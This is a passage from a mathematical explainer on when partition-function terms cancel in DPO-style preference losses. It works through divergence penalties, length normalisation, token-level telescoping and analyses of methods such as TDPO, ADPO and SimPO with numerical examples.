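| Chi-squared | u − 1 | −1 | 0, 0.267, 0.733 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u + log u | −∞ | 0.087, 0.331, 0.582 |

The chi-squared penalty, f(u) = ½(u − 1)², fails because f′(u) falls only to −1 as u approaches 0. The best policy never produces A, and the formula without α gives a reward difference between B and A of 0.25 × 0.891 = 0.223. The true difference is 0.693, and the missing 0.470 is α(A). This term can't be recovered from the policy, because any reward for A below 0.470 leads to the same policy. The formula still gives the exact difference between C and B, because both have positive probability.

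With β = 1, the same penalty gives a best policy of 0.257, 0.362 and 0.380, every α is zero and all the differences are correct. Clipping begins when β falls below 0.485, the gap between the reference model's average reward and the reward of A. A developer who doesn't know the true rewards cannot check this in advance, so the safe choice is a penalty that rules out clipping. Total variation, another member of the family, fails more completely because its f′ takes only the values −½ and ½, which is too little information to reconstruct a reward.

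*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared penalty for a different reason, arguing that KL is too weak to keep a policy away from responses that the data barely cover. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 11, ignoring constant factors. The paper's method, χPO, keeps some KL in the penalty so that α vanishes, and replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with φ(u) = u + log u. It also clips the difference between the two φ terms, after λ(x) has cancelled.

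Huang and colleagues show that their guarantees hold for φ(u) = u + γ log u with any positive KL weight γ up to 1. With γ = 0.01, the ratio u for A must be around 10⁻⁸², because the term −βγ log u takes over the role of α(A). The identity remains exact, but it now depends on differences between extremely small probabilities.

Two penalties can produce very different models even when the multiplier cancels for both. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, Wang and colleagues measured an alignment accuracy of 67.2 per cent with the usual KL penalty and 54.3 per cent with forward KL. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, was 12.25 with the usual penalty and 13.01 with forward KL.

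### One β and one weight for both responses

Suppose a loss multiplies each response's reward by its own weight, c_w for the chosen response and c_l for the rejected one. Substituting r = s + β log Z(x) gives

c_w r_w − c_l r_l = c_w s_w − c_l s_l + β(c_w − c_l) log Z(x).

The last term is zero only if the weights are equal or Z(x) = 1. Multiplying the whole difference by a weight, or subtracting a fixed margin from it, does not prevent the cancellation.

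If the two responses in a pair use different values of β, their rewards contain different partition terms, β_w log Z_w and β_l log Z_l, where each Z is computed with its own β. In the three-response example, β log Z is 0.642 at β = 1 and 1.009 at β = 0.25, so the terms do not cancel. The two values of β also give different optimal policies, so no single π_θ can stand in for both. β may vary from prompt to prompt, because each prompt has its own objective.

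Length normalisation is the most common source of unequal weights. Longer responses have lower total probabilities, so it is tempting to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. If the chosen response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 20, the weights are 1/10 and 1/20, and the remainder is

β(0.10 − 0.05) log Z(x) = 0.05 β log Z(x).

Suppose C has 10 tokens and B has 20. With β = 1, the length-normalised rewards differ by 0.1386 − 0.0347 = 0.104, and the length-normalised log-ratios by 0.072. The remainder is 0.032, almost a third of the correct difference. It matters even though the factor 0.05 is small, because the normalisation shrinks the rewards as well. If C has 20 tokens and B has 10, the normalised rewards are equal and the judge should be indifferent, but the normalised log-ratio is still 0.032 higher for C.

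These errors don't average out if either the chosen or the rejected responses tend to be longer. For example, when log Z is positive and the chosen responses are usually longer, leaving out the remainder usually overstates their lead. A better estimate of Z wouldn't make this a sound model of preferences either. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the normalised difference by 0.5, so the model's predictions depend on the absolute level of the rewards, which can't be determined from comparisons.

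Some methods avoid the problem by defining a length-normalised reward from the start. SimPO, which uses no reference model, sets the reward to β times the average log-probability per token. Two earlier ranking methods, RRHF and PRO, also score responses by log-probability divided by length, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). These losses are not derived by solving the KL-penalised objective, so they have no Z to remove, but they also do not target that objective's optimum. If a prompt has only two possible responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 20, and judges like them equally, equal average log-probabilities require a probability of 0.618 for the shorter response and 0.382 for the longer. DPO with a reference model that gave each response a probability of one half would leave them at one half.

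*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a certain kind of preference data, the log-ratio plus a constant is the only reward form that recovers the target policy. In its synthetic test, DPO came closer to the target than SimPO and three other methods. The test data were built to satisfy the theorem's condition, so the result confirms the theorem but does not rank the methods for ordinary use. A derivation that includes the division by length in its definition of the reward does not need to address Z, but one that starts from the KL-penalised optimum and then divides by length has to account for 0.05 β log Z(x).

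Weights that vary between tokens within one response need a separate argument, because they do not multiply a single β log Z(x).

### Responses the reference model rules out

Suppose a fourth response, G, has a reward of 5 and zero probability under the reference model. G adds nothing to Z, which stays at 1.9, and the comparisons among A, B and C remain exact. But π∗ also gives G zero probability, whatever its reward, so G's log-ratio is undefined and DPO cannot express a comparison between G and C.

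For a given pair, both responses must have positive probability under the reference model. Their rewards must also be finite, since a reward of minus infinity would give π∗(y|x) = 0. To represent every reward class, as in Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, the reference model must give all responses positive probability. Won and colleagues assume this of every policy they consider. Huang and colleagues handle violations by convention, treating the log-likelihood that DPO maximises as minus infinity if a policy gives probability to a response the reference model excludes.

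Exact zeros are rare, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. They can occur when developers block tokens, cap the length of responses or apply a sampling filter that discards unlikely tokens and then use the filtered probabilities as π_ref. Very small probabilities do not break the identity. If G's reference probability were one in a million, its log-ratio would be 4.358, and adding log Z would still give its reward of 5.

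Small probabilities suggest that the reference model is a poor match for the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch.

### Extra terms in the reward

Developers sometimes add a term to the reward that people's choices do not reflect. If the term g(x) depends only on the prompt, such as a bonus for difficult questions, it vanishes by the same subtraction as Z. A term h(x, y) that depends on the response changes the best policy to one proportional to π_ref · exp((r + h)/β). Solving for r gives

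r(x, y) = β log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − h(x, y) + β log Z_h(x),

where Z_h is the partition function for r + h. Although Z_h contains h for every possible response, it is still one number per prompt, so it cancels. The term h itself remains:

r_w − r_l = s_w − s_l − ( h_w − h_l ).

A typical h is a length penalty, such as −0.02 per token. Suppose A and B have 10 tokens each and C has 20. With β = 1, Z_h is 1.437 and the log-ratios of C and B differ by 0.493. Subtracting h_C − h_B = −0.2 restores the true difference of 0.693. Without this correction, the loss would fit the difference in log-ratios to 0.693, and the trained policy would contain no length penalty.

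Adding a length penalty therefore leaves a remainder that we can compute by counting tokens, whereas dividing by length leaves a multiple of log Z. If people's choices already reflect their dislike of long answers, that dislike is part of the reward r, and the standard loss needs no extra term.

In the table, s is the log-ratio, and the remainder is the term a correct derivation must add to the difference computed from the policies.

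| Condition | Test | Remainder if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences depend only on reward differences | Add 10 to every reward and check that no probability changes | β log Z(x) stays inside the preference formula |
| The penalty keeps every response's probability above zero | Check that f′(u) → −∞ as u → 0 | α(y_l) − α(y_w) |
| Both responses have the same weight | Compare the factors that multiply the two rewards | β(c_w − c_l) log Z(x) |
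| Both responses have the same β | Check that β depends on nothing but the prompt | β_w log Z_w − β_l log Z_l, with two different best policies |
| The reference model allows both responses | Check that π_ref(y_w\|x) and π_ref(y_l\|x) are positive | None can be computed, because a log-ratio is undefined |
| Extra reward terms depend only on the prompt | Replace one response and see whether the term changes | h(x, y_l) − h(x, y_w) |

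## When per-token partition functions cancel along the response

So far, a response has counted as a single choice, with one partition function for the prompt. But a language model chooses one token at a time, and many later losses assign rewards or weights to individual tokens. Their derivations contain a partition function at every token, and subtracting one response's reward from another's removes only a few of these terms. The rest can still cancel, because in the exact solution each one appears twice within the same response, with opposite signs.

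### One partition function per prefix

In reinforcement learning, a decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule that determines the next state, and a reward for each action. For text, the state is the *prefix* s, the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token u, and the next state s′ is s with u appended. The process starts at the prompt x and stops when the model produces an end-of-response token. Each token has a reward r(s, u), and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

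This includes the usual case in which people or a reward model score only the finished response. The last token receives the whole score and the others receive zero. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that PPO already optimises language models in this token-by-token setting. The objective does not change, because π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. The log-ratio of a response is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the KL penalty adds up in the same way.

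Suppose that someone applies the formula for the best policy separately at each prefix. The probabilities of the next token must add up to one, so every prefix has its own partition function Z(s), and a token's reward is its log-ratio plus β log Z(s). Adding up the tokens of each response and subtracting leaves a term

δ = β Σ log Z(s) over the prefixes of y_w − β Σ log Z(s) over the prefixes of y_l.

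The partition-function terms cancel at the prompt and at every other prefix the two responses share. After the first token that differs, the responses share no more prefixes, even if later tokens match, because each prefix includes all the tokens before it. For two 100-token responses with different first tokens, 198 terms remain. *TGDPO* (2025) writes out a remainder of this form, with additional weights on the tokens, and *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also has a partition function at every prefix. One-step objectives, which optimise each token separately, need other arguments to handle these terms.

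### Solving from the last token backwards

An objective for the whole response must account for what can follow each token. When only one token remains to be chosen after a prefix s, the problem is the same as choosing among A, B and C, so the best attainable value is again β log Z(s). We call this the *soft value* of the prefix, V(s).

One token earlier, choosing u earns r(s, u) immediately and leads to a prefix worth V(s′). The quantity to maximise is therefore r(s, u) + V(s′), minus the usual penalty, and the formula for the best policy applies with this sum in place of the reward:

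V(s) = β log Σ_u π_ref(u|s) · exp( (r(s, u) + V(s′))/β ),

π∗(u|s) = π_ref(u|s) · exp( (r(s, u) + V(s′) − V(s))/β ).

The solution to the whole problem starts from V = 0 at the end of a response, where no rewards remain, and repeats the step backwards until it reaches the prompt. In reinforcement learning, this kind of recursion is called a *Bellman equation*. The partition function at a prefix is still exp(V(s)/β), but it now includes all later rewards.

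Taking logarithms of the second formula gives the log-ratio of one token:

β log( π∗(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) = r(s, u) + V(s′) − V(s).

It equals the token's reward plus the change in soft value that the token causes. Let s₀ be the prompt and s_t the prefix after t tokens. For a response of T tokens, the changes in value add up to

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] = V(s_T) − V(s₀).

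Every intermediate value occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. Since V(s_T) is zero, the log-ratio of the whole response is

β log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x).

The one-step calculation was wrong because it included V(s), which normalises the choice at a prefix, but omitted V(s′), the value of the next prefix.

Substituting the recursion into itself until it reaches complete responses shows that the remaining term, V(x), equals β log Z(x), with the same Z(x) as in the original derivation. Both responses share this term, so it cancels and leaves the standard DPO loss. Existing DPO implementations need no changes because they already sum token log-probabilities.

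### A tree with four responses

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The reference model gives each token a probability of one half at every step, β is 1, and exp(r) is 4 for aa, 2 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. The whole reward comes at the last token.

After a, the partition function is ½·4 + ½·2 = 3. After b, it is ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. The first token has no reward of its own, so the partition function at the start is the average of these two values, ½·3 + ½·1 = 2. Averaging exp(r) over the four complete responses also gives 2. The soft values are the logarithms of these partition functions: 1.099 after a, 0 after b and 0.693 at the start.

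The best policy therefore chooses *a* as the first token with probability ½·3/2 = 0.75. After *a*, it chooses *a* again with probability 2/3, and after *b*, it chooses each token with probability 1/2.

| Response | Best policy | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 | 0.693 |
| ba | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
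| bb | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |

In every row the sum of the log-ratios is 0.693 below the reward, which is the soft value of the start. For aa, the telescoping is

(0 + 1.099 − 0.693) + (1.386 + 0 − 1.099) = 1.386 − 0.693.

The value of the prefix a is added at the first token and subtracted at the second. For ba, the same calculation gives (0 + 0 − 0.693) + (0 + 0 − 0) = −0.693. The totals for aa and ba differ by 0.693 − (−0.693) = 1.386, which is the true difference in reward, even though the prefixes a and b have different partition functions, 3 and 1.

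A derivation that added V(s) at each prefix but omitted V(s′) would give a difference of 2.485. The error, 1.099, is the soft value after a minus the soft value after b.

### What the telescoping requires

The argument needs both responses to start from the same state. If they do not, V(x_w) − V(x_l) remains.

The cancellation also requires each token to determine the next prefix. Appending a token to a text always meets this condition, even though the model samples the token at random. A call to an external tool may not, because the same call can return different results. The expected soft value of the next prefix then need not equal the soft value of the prefix reached. Rafailov and colleagues extend their analysis to image diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. The policy there is also random, but its action is the next image, so the action determines the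 next state.

Each response must be complete for the last value to be zero. If we cut the responses in the tree after one token, neither a nor b has earned any reward, yet their log-ratios differ by 1.099, which is V(a) − V(b). Judging complete responses and later truncating them to fit a length limit leaves the same kind of difference. A limit that also applies when the model generates text doesn't cause this problem, because reaching it ends the response and there is no later reward to count.

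The identity is still useful for an unfinished response if the value of the last prefix is kept: the reward so far plus that value equals the log-ratio so far plus V(x). Rafailov and colleagues add β log π_ref to both sides and conclude that searching for partial responses with high reward and high value amounts to searching for those with high probability under the trained policy. (They print the constant V(x) with the wrong sign, which does not affect the search.) They tested this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at a time, on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. On 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over a single beam. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long. The gain is consistent with the identity but is weak evidence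 for it, because searching for more likely text can also help a language model without preference training.

Finally, the reward for a response must be the sum of its token rewards. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in their short version of the proof in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. It excludes very little, because any score for a complete response can be written as such a sum by assigning the whole score to the last token. However, both this sum and the sum of log-ratios must give every token full weight.

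### Discounts and other token weights

Suppose that a loss multiplies the log-ratio of token t by a weight w_t. For the policy that solves the original, unweighted problem, collecting the terms that contain each soft value gives

Σ_t w_t · (log-ratio of token t) = Σ_t w_t r_t − w₁V(x) + Σ_{t<T} (w_t − w_{t+1}) V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward of token t. The last sum disappears if all the weights within a response are equal, as they are in length normalisation. If the weights change from token to token, values of intermediate prefixes remain, and the other response has different prefixes.

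The most common unequal weights are w_t = γ^(t−1), where the *discount* γ is a number below 1, so each successive token counts less. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) put these weights into the DPO loss in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, after observing that DPO changes a model's predictions most at the beginning of a response and that the model is already confident about later tokens.

Adding the weights to an ordinary DPO derivation would leave

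(1 − γ) · [ V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) V(s_{T−1}) ]

for each response. Choosing γ close to 1 does not make this negligible. With γ = 0.98 and 100 tokens, the coefficients of the soft values add up to 0.86, so the remainder is most of a weighted average of the intermediate values.

Shao and colleagues avoid this remainder by putting the discount into the decision process as well. In their appendix, a token's log-ratio is r(s, u) + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying by γ^(t−1) and adding up gives

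Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (log-ratio of token t) = Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t + γ^T V(s_T) − V(x),

and the last value is zero as before. The intermediate values telescope because the same γ multiplies the next value in the Bellman equation and separates the weights of neighbouring tokens. *TIS-DPO* (2024) uses a matching discount in a similar way, adding and subtracting γ times the next value to turn discounted token rewards into discounted advantages. (An *advantage* measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix.)

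The discounted version solves a different problem. It assumes that people's choices depend on the discounted total, so a serious mistake in the last sentence counts for less than the same mistake in the first. The policy is optimal for discounted rewards and a discounted penalty. If any of these parts is not discounted, a remainder returns. The table compares aa with ba for γ = 0.5, which gives the first token weight 1 and the second weight ½.

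| Policy optimal for | Log-ratios | Judges' total | Difference from the policies | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewards | Full | Full | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Discounted rewards | Discounted | Discounted | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Full rewards | Discounted | Discounted | 1.242 | 0.693 |
| Discounted rewards | Full | Full | 0.837 | 1.386 |

Both mismatches produce an error of 0.549, which is half the difference between the soft values after a and after b.

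Shao and colleagues report clear gains over DPO from the discount, but β complicates the comparison. By default, they count the weights from the beginning of the prompt, so the first token of a response to a 100-token prompt already has a weight of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. This factor is the same for both responses, so it does not affect the cancellation. But it has the same effect on the loss as reducing β from 0.1 to 0.013, and the size of the reduction depends on the prompt's length.

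Results in the appendix show that lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 in DPO removes most of the discounted method's apparent advantage on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical queries. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had a win rate of 56.7 per cent after DPO with β = 0.1, 65.2 per cent with β = 0.01, and 66.4 per cent with the discount. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo, the figures were 59.0, 63.6 and 62.3. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for response length, the discounted method kept a lead of about 3 to 5 points on all three models.

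Shao and colleagues also derive a bound on how much reward the discounted policy loses when it is evaluated without a discount. For 500 tokens with rewards between −R and R, the discount contributes 900R to the bound at γ = 0.98. The total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 1,000R, so the bound gives little reason to choose that γ.

Selecting some tokens and ignoring the rest is a more extreme weighting, with weights of 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues rank tokens by the log-ratios of a small DPO-trained model, then train a larger model on the 30 per cent they consider most important. The log-ratios of the selected tokens do not telescope, but Yang and colleagues' final loss does not need them to because, like SimPO, it uses no reference model and is not derived from the KL-penalised objective.

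### Which token rewards are equivalent?

For complete responses, equivalent rewards differ only by a function of the prompt. Token rewards allow more freedom. Rafailov and colleagues call two token rewards equivalent if

r′(s, u) = r(s, u) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the prefix, known as a *potential*. This operation, *potential-based shaping*, comes from earlier work by Ng, Harada and Russell on reinforcement learning. It moves reward between tokens. In the tree, let Φ be 0.693 after a and zero everywhere else. The first a now earns 0.693 instead of nothing, while the tokens after it earn 0.693 and 0 instead of 1.386 and 0.693. The totals for all four responses are the same as before, and so are the best policy and every log-ratio in the table.

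Shaping changes the total reward for a response by Φ at its end minus Φ at the prompt. The potential must therefore be the same at the end of every response, normally zero. The paper's definition of equivalence does not include this requirement. Without it, one could cancel the whole reward for aa by setting Φ to −1.386 at the end of aa and to zero elsewhere. The theorem supplies the condition by requiring a soft value of zero at every terminal state.

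With that condition, Theorem 1 states that every class of token rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model contains one of the form

r(s, u) = β log( π(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) )

for some policy π. The proof follows from the telescoping identity, because the log-ratio of the best policy is the original token reward shaped with Φ = V. The converse is true as well. If two token rewards give every response to a prompt the same total, up to a constant for that prompt, a potential connects them. One can construct it by adding up their differences along the path to each prefix, since a prefix has only one possible history.

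The paper says this result shows that DPO can represent any "dense" reward, meaning one that may give points at every token. More precisely, DPO can represent the totals of any dense reward and an optimal policy for it. A token's log-ratio is a soft advantage, which combines the reward the token earned with the change in what the response can still earn. For example, the first *a* in the tree has a log-ratio of 0.405, although its original reward was zero.

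This explains why log-ratios can identify mistakes even when people compare only complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The DPO-trained model gave the changed words noticeably lower log-ratios, while the log-ratios of most other words barely changed. They show three examples and call the evidence qualitative. The evidence suggests that the model has learned which words damage a summary, but not that it has recovered a separate true reward for each word.

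### Autoregressive DPO

All the losses so far have compared complete responses, even when their rewards or weights varied between tokens. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, move the comparison itself to the prefixes. Their method, ADPO, assumes that a choice between two responses consists of a series of Bradley–Terry comparisons. The first is between the responses' opening tokens, the next between their first two tokens, and so on, and the chosen response wins every one. Writing d_t for the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses' t-th tokens, the losses for one pair are

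DPO: −log σ( Σ_t d_t )  and  ADPO: −Σ_t log σ( d_t ).

With the sum outside σ, the partition functions must cancel separately at each position. ADPO gives every prefix a reward and applies the one-step formula, so each reward is a log-ratio plus β log Z for the preceding prefix. The β log Z terms cancel by subtraction up to and including the first token at which the responses differ. For later tokens the prefixes differ, so the terms need not cancel, and they cannot telescope because each σ contains the terms for only one position.

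Oi and colleagues remove the remaining terms by redefining the reward. In the appendix, they subtract β log Z from each prefix reward and use the adjusted reward in both the comparisons and the policy. Every prefix then has a partition function of 1, and the ADPO loss follows exactly. The derivation is valid if people's comparisons depend on these adjusted rewards.

The paper justifies the adjustment by treating two prefix rewards as equivalent when they differ by a function of the earlier tokens. Its Proposition 1 proves that each equivalence class contains a log-ratio. The algebra is correct, but such rewards can give different choice probabilities because the function can take different values for the two responses. In the tree, with the whole reward on the last token, the second comparison between aa and ba favours aa with probability σ(1.386) = 0.8. The adjustment reduces this probability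 to σ(0.288) = 0.571.

Normalising at each prefix without soft values can also change the policy. Both first tokens become equally likely because neither has a reward of its own. The probabilities of aa, ab, ba and bb are then 1/3, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/4, so the policy produces ab less often than ba, although ab has the higher reward. The policy's objective is 0.549, while the maximum is 0.693.

Oi and colleagues state that ADPO preserves the optimal solution of the KL-penalised objective. Their proof adds up the prefix rewards and normalises once over all complete responses, whereas ADPO's policy normalises at every prefix. The two agree if the prefix rewards include the change in soft value and so take the form r(s, u) + V(s′) − V(s), because each prefix then has a partition function of 1. Other ways of dividing a response's reward among its prefixes can give different policies.

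Multiplying the probabilities of the separate comparisons is a further assumption. Under the unadjusted rewards, aa beats ba in both comparisons with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and ba beats aa in both with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The remaining 0.5 is the probability that each response wins one comparison, an outcome that a preference dataset never records. Given that one response wins both, aa wins with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This is the Bradley–Terry probability for the total reward, and the same calculation with any number of prefixes gives σ(Σ_t d_t), the probability in the DPO loss. ADPO does not condition on one response winning every comparison, so its loss for a given pair and policy is never lower than DPO's.

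ADPO also favours a larger difference between the responses than DPO does. Suppose people choose aa over ba 80 per cent of the time and the policy only has to fit this pair. DPO's expected loss is smallest when the log-ratios of the complete responses differ by 1.386. ADPO's is smallest when the difference is 1.386 in each of the two comparisons, or 2.773 in total. With many comparisons, the policy could be pushed much further from the reference model than the stated β suggests.

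ADPO does not have to compare single tokens. It can divide each response into segments, add the log-ratios inside a segment before applying σ, and add the resulting losses. One segment gives DPO exactly. The main experiments use 256 segments per response. Oi and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, and ADPO was more accurate than DPO for all of them:

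| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.37 | 68.08 | 18.00 | 21.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.03 | 78.32 | 39.80 | 41.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.96 | 88.10 | 53.80 | 55.40 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 67.78 | 69.98 | 32.00 | 33.40 |

The standard deviations over three training runs were below 0.8 points, so most of these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate conversation experiment, ADPO raised Llama 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.3 to 45.8 per cent, compared with 44.7 for SimPO. But with 16 segments, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 was 52.4 per cent, lower than with DPO. With the main setting, Gemma gained 1.4 points on the same benchmark, but the average length of its answers rose from 895 to 2,192.

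These results support ADPO as a training loss, but they cannot confirm its assumptions about how people choose, because the datasets contain no judgements of prefixes. They also do not show how much of the gain comes from a weaker effective penalty. Oi and colleagues found that ADPO outperformed DPO on GSM8K at β = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but with up to 256 comparisons per response, a fair test would also need DPO results at a much smaller β.

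## Replacing the per-token partition function by a divergence, a bound or a ratio

The telescoping argument requires a policy that accounts for all later tokens when choosing the next one. Many token-level methods instead use a one-step objective, which takes each prefix as given and treats later tokens as separate problems. The partition function Z(s) at a prefix then sums only over the vocabulary, which is few enough terms to sum, but each term contains an unmeasured reward or value. Subtracting one response's expression from the other's cancels the log Z(s) terms only at prefixes the two responses share, and the remaining ones don't telescope.

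*Se-DPO* (2026), which gives each token position its own penalty strength β_t, notes that the partition functions generally do not cancel even when β_t is fixed, because the two responses lead to different contexts. The cause is the separate optimisation and not the unequal penalties. If we solve the whole-response problem backwards with β_t at position t, every token satisfies

β_t log( π∗(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) = r(s, u) + V(s′) − V(s),

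and the soft values telescope as before. In the two-token tree, a penalty of 1 on the first token and 2 on the second gives weighted log-ratio differences of 1.070 and 0.317 between aa and ba. They add up to 1.386, the true difference in reward. A one-step objective has no such identity and needs another way to deal with Z(s).

### Subtracting the reference model's average

Yongcheng Zeng and colleagues proposed token-level DPO (TDPO) in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*. They value a token by what happens if the reference model writes the rest of the response. Let Q(s, u) be the expected total reward from token u onwards under that assumption, and let V_ref(s) be the average of Q(s, u) over the reference model's own choices of u. The difference, A(s, u) = Q(s, u) − V_ref(s), is the reference model's advantage for the token. At each prefix, TDPO maximises

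Σ_u π(u|s) · A(s, u) − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ),

with prefixes taken from the preference dataset, as *TGDPO* also did later. Zeng and colleagues justify the objective with a lemma: a policy whose average advantage is never negative at any prefix earns at least as much expected reward as the reference model. The optimum meets this condition, because a policy can always score zero by copying the reference model.

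Writing π₁ for the one-step optimum, the usual formula gives

Q(s, u) = β log( π₁(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) + β log Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_u π_ref(u|s) · exp( Q(s, u)/β ).

Zeng and colleagues state that DPO's cancellation is unavailable here, because Z(s) takes different values along the two responses. For this objective they are right. They remove it by subtracting an average at the same prefix. Averaging both sides over the reference model's choices of u leaves log Z(s) unchanged, since it is the same for every token:

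V_ref(s) = −β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π₁(·|s) ) + β log Z(s).

The KL divergence appears because the reference model's average of log(π₁/π_ref) is, by definition, minus that divergence. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the key line:

A(s, u) = β log( π₁(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π₁(·|s) ).

The right-hand side no longer contains the partition function and can be computed from two models. The divergence is forward KL, with the reference model as its first argument, whereas the objective's penalty puts the trained policy first.

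It remains to connect advantages with people's choices. The advantages of a response's tokens add up to r(x, y) − V_ref(x), because the values V_ref telescope just as soft values do. Both responses share V_ref(x), so the difference between their rewards equals the difference between their summed advantages. Define the *sequential KL* of a response, K(y), as the sum of the forward KL divergences at all its prefixes. Theorem 4.5 in the TDPO paper then states that

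P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( s_w − s_l + δ ), with δ = β K(y_w) − β K(y_l),

where s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the complete responses. (The paper defines δ with the opposite sign and subtracts it.) Replacing π₁ by the model in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for the first version, TDPO1.

In the two-token tree, the reference model's average reward is 1.040 after a and 0 after b. The one-step policy therefore chooses a as the first token with probability e^1.040/(e^1.040 + 1) = 0.739, compared with 0.75 for the whole-response optimum. Its second-token probabilities match those of the optimum because no tokens follow.

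| Token | Log-ratio | Forward KL at the prefix | Sum (the advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First a of aa | 0.390 | 0.129 | 0.520 |
| Second a of aa | 0.288 | 0.059 | 0.347 |
| First b of ba | −0.649 | 0.129 | −0.520 |
| Second a of ba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios of `aa` and `ba` differ by 1.327, which is 0.059 less than the true difference of 1.386. The KL terms at the start are equal and cancel, and the KL term after the token `a` accounts for the remaining 0.059.

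### What TDPO's theorem leaves out

Every step from the one-step objective to Theorem 4.5 is exact if the conditions for telescoping hold. The objective differs from DPO's in that it assumes the reference model will write the rest of the response, although the trained policy will.

In the tree this hardly matters, since the one-step policy scores 0.6928 on the KL-penalised objective and the best policy 0.6931. It can matter a great deal when a prefix has one excellent and one terrible continuation. Suppose the rewards are 2 for aa, −2 for ab, and 0.5 for both ba and bb. Under the reference model, the average reward is 0 after a and 0.5 after b, so the one-step policy starts with a only 38 per cent of the time. A policy that can choose its own second token should usually start with a, because it can then nearly always continue to aa. The whole-response optimum starts with a 70 per cent of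 the time and scores 0.995, against 0.781 for the one-step policy. TDPO's identity still holds exactly here. The log-ratios of aa and ba differ by only 0.175, but the KL terms add 1.325, giving the correct reward difference of 1.5.

With enough comparisons and a flexible enough policy, TDPO1 therefore converges to the one-step policy while DPO converges to the whole-response optimum, even when both are trained on the same data. The KL correction applies only to the one-step policy. Adding it to the log-ratios of DPO's optimum in the original tree would give 1.386 + 0.059 = 1.445, which is as wrong as omitting it for the one-step policy.

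TDPO's correction also requires the reference model's full distribution over the vocabulary at every prefix, whereas DPO needs only two numbers per pair from that model. The code printed in the paper's appendix leaves out the sums over tokens, which an implementation must compute before applying σ.

### The second version of TDPO

Zeng and colleagues found a drawback in their exact loss. Since K(y_w) enters with a plus sign, training can lower the loss by moving the policy further from the reference model along the chosen response. Their second version, TDPO2, changes the loss to

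−log σ( s_w − s_l − α [ β K(y_l) − sg( β K(y_w) ) ] ),

where sg is a *stop-gradient*: the computer uses the value of the term but treats it as a constant when working out how to change the model. The factor α scales the whole correction, and the paper's experiments mostly use 0.5.

Neither change follows from the theorem. With α = 0.5, the one-step policy's predicted log-odds for aa against ba are 1.357 instead of 1.386. To see the effect of the stop-gradient, suppose that judges choose one response in a pair with probability p, and that the model already predicts p correctly. In TDPO1, the updates from the two possible labels then cancel on average. In TDPO2, the stop-gradient leaves only the rejected response's KL term to contribute for each label, so the average gradient is p(1 − p)αβ times the gradient of the sum of both sequential KLs. Training therefore keeps moving the policy towards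 the reference model, even with α = 1. TDPO2 is best understood as a preference loss with an added forward-KL penalty whose form was suggested by a derivation.

The penalty leaves the two responses partly coupled. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) splits the gradient into one part per response and finds that the same coefficient multiplies both, as in DPO. The KL term changes only the direction of the rejected response's part.

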